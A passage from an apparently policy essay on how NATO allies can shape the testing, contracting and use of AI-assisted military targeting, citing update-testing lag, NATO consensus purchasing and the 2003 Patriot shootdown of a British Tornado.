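| Conditions on data or bases | Britain's limit on strikes from its bases against Iran | Places and sensors that are hard to replace | High, if planners have to work around them |
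| National refusal | A red card on a strike | Control of the country's own forces | Highest, because those forces drop out |

Gupta proposes that contracts bar suppliers from withdrawing a service during a conflict, require them to disclose material changes in a model's abilities or accuracy, and make someone legally accountable when AI-assisted targeting harms civilians. The disclosure clause is the easiest to enforce because a ministry can withhold payment until it has tested the new version.

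The longer a ministry takes to test a model update, the longer its forces use a different version from their ally's. Suppose a supplier updates its model every 30 days and the ministry needs 14 days to test each version. The ministry's forces will then be one version behind their ally's 47 per cent of the time, and the two may label the same vehicle differently. If testing takes three days, the figure falls to 10 per cent. A ministry that asks for a clause letting it test updates before adopting them should therefore pay for testers and keep a set of test images ready.

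A contract that bars a supplier from withdrawing gives a ministry limited protection, because the supplier has to obey its own government. Anthropic did so over the export controls of June 2026, and no foreign contract would have changed that. The ministry would do better to ask for a copy of the software that it can run on its own computers, with a refund if updates stop.

Companies that want money from the European Defence Fund must design their products to meet its rule on human control, even if other customers don't ask for it. NATO could set similar conditions on the AI it buys from its common budget. Members approve that spending by consensus, so one government could withhold approval until the purchase includes an accuracy test or a stop drill. The requirement would then cover everyone who uses the system, including American officers at NATO headquarters. But Washington could also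 refuse to approve the test. A small country that held up a popular project would quickly lose goodwill, so it should use this tactic only for a requirement it can describe in one sentence.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to lead the REAIM process without worrying about how much the United States and China take part. The middle powers started the process, so they have the contacts to lead it. A shared standard would also help suppliers, who would find it easier to build one product for 24 NATO members than to meet 24 sets of rules.

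Much depends on which allies join. In the earlier example, when testing added a net cost of 1, the small state joined a tested network once 58 per cent of allied forces belonged to it. That threshold is invented, but the force sizes used here are real. The United States has a little under two fifths of NATO's uniformed personnel, so the other 31 members together have about 62 per cent, just above the threshold. The 24 members that endorsed the A Coruña text have only about 54 per cent, but with Poland they would have about 60 per cent, which is enough to pass it.

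Counting soldiers overstates the standard's influence, because many allies care more about connecting to American forces than to anyone else's. Still, the count is a reason for supporters of a European test to try hardest to persuade Poland, which has just bought Maven and will choose how to test it.

Allies' data and bases give them very uneven leverage over the United States. Norway monitors the waters that Russia's northern submarines cross to reach the Atlantic, and the United States would struggle to replace the intelligence Norway gathers there. A landlocked ally with few sensors has much less to offer. Washington can also respond by withholding its own intelligence, and its suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025 showed how quickly it can do so.

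A condition is therefore more likely to work if it asks little of the Americans. Requesting the records of strikes that used Norwegian data is modest, but requesting a veto over which model American officers use would probably fail and might end the exchange. The ally should also attach its condition to the data in a form software can read before an operation begins, because planners in a hurry will skip a condition that exists only in a diplomatic letter.

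**National refusal.** A government can always keep its own aircraft out of a strike or decline to install a system. This protects its officers from breaking their own country's law but, as with the red card, it may not stop the strike. Refusal has more effect when several allies refuse together or when nobody else can do the job. A government that expects to refuse AI-nominated strikes should tell its allies in peacetime which tasks it will take on instead, such as air defence or patrols, so that its first refusal does not look like desertion.

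### Would stricter rules weaken deterrence?

Some allies will object that keeping the shared rules helps Russia. NATO deters an attack partly by showing that its forces can find and hit an invader quickly, and its plan for the eastern flank depends on shared data to do so. If half the alliance waits for a test while the rest fight, the commander loses forces when they are most needed. Different rules would also leave one headquarters running two procedures, and an enemy could concentrate on the sector held by the slower group. Horowitz and Kahn, who favour cooperation, warn that international talks could lose touch with what armies are doing. Commanders may then ignore the rules.

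The objection is strong against rules that take time at the moment of firing, because allies then have to choose between caution and speed. A ten-minute legal review is a serious handicap when a missile is two minutes away. The objection is much weaker against rules that take time beforehand. An army can measure false alarms, rehearse a stop order and agree on data labels in peacetime without adding a second to a later engagement, and allies mainly have to pay for testers.

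Skipping the tests can divide an alliance too. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile. British investigators found that the software's criteria for anti-radar missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might have had. They also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. A test with allied aircraft under local conditions might well have exposed the overly broad criteria.

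Britain stayed in the war, so one accident need not break an alliance. But Britain had sent its forces willingly, and the software was only part of one American unit. A wrong label in a system that every ally shares could reach all their headquarters at once, and governments that had never tested the system would have no evidence to reassure their pilots or parliaments. Some would probably disconnect until they knew what had gone wrong, and the commander would lose their data during a war.

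That risk is greatest for software that an army adopts in a crisis, when there is no time for a full test. The shorter emergency test should include a check against allies' vehicles and aircraft as well as the stop drills. Outside emergencies, allies can set their strictest requirements for the work done before a system enters service, and keep the slower target-by-target review for planned strikes on people and buildings.
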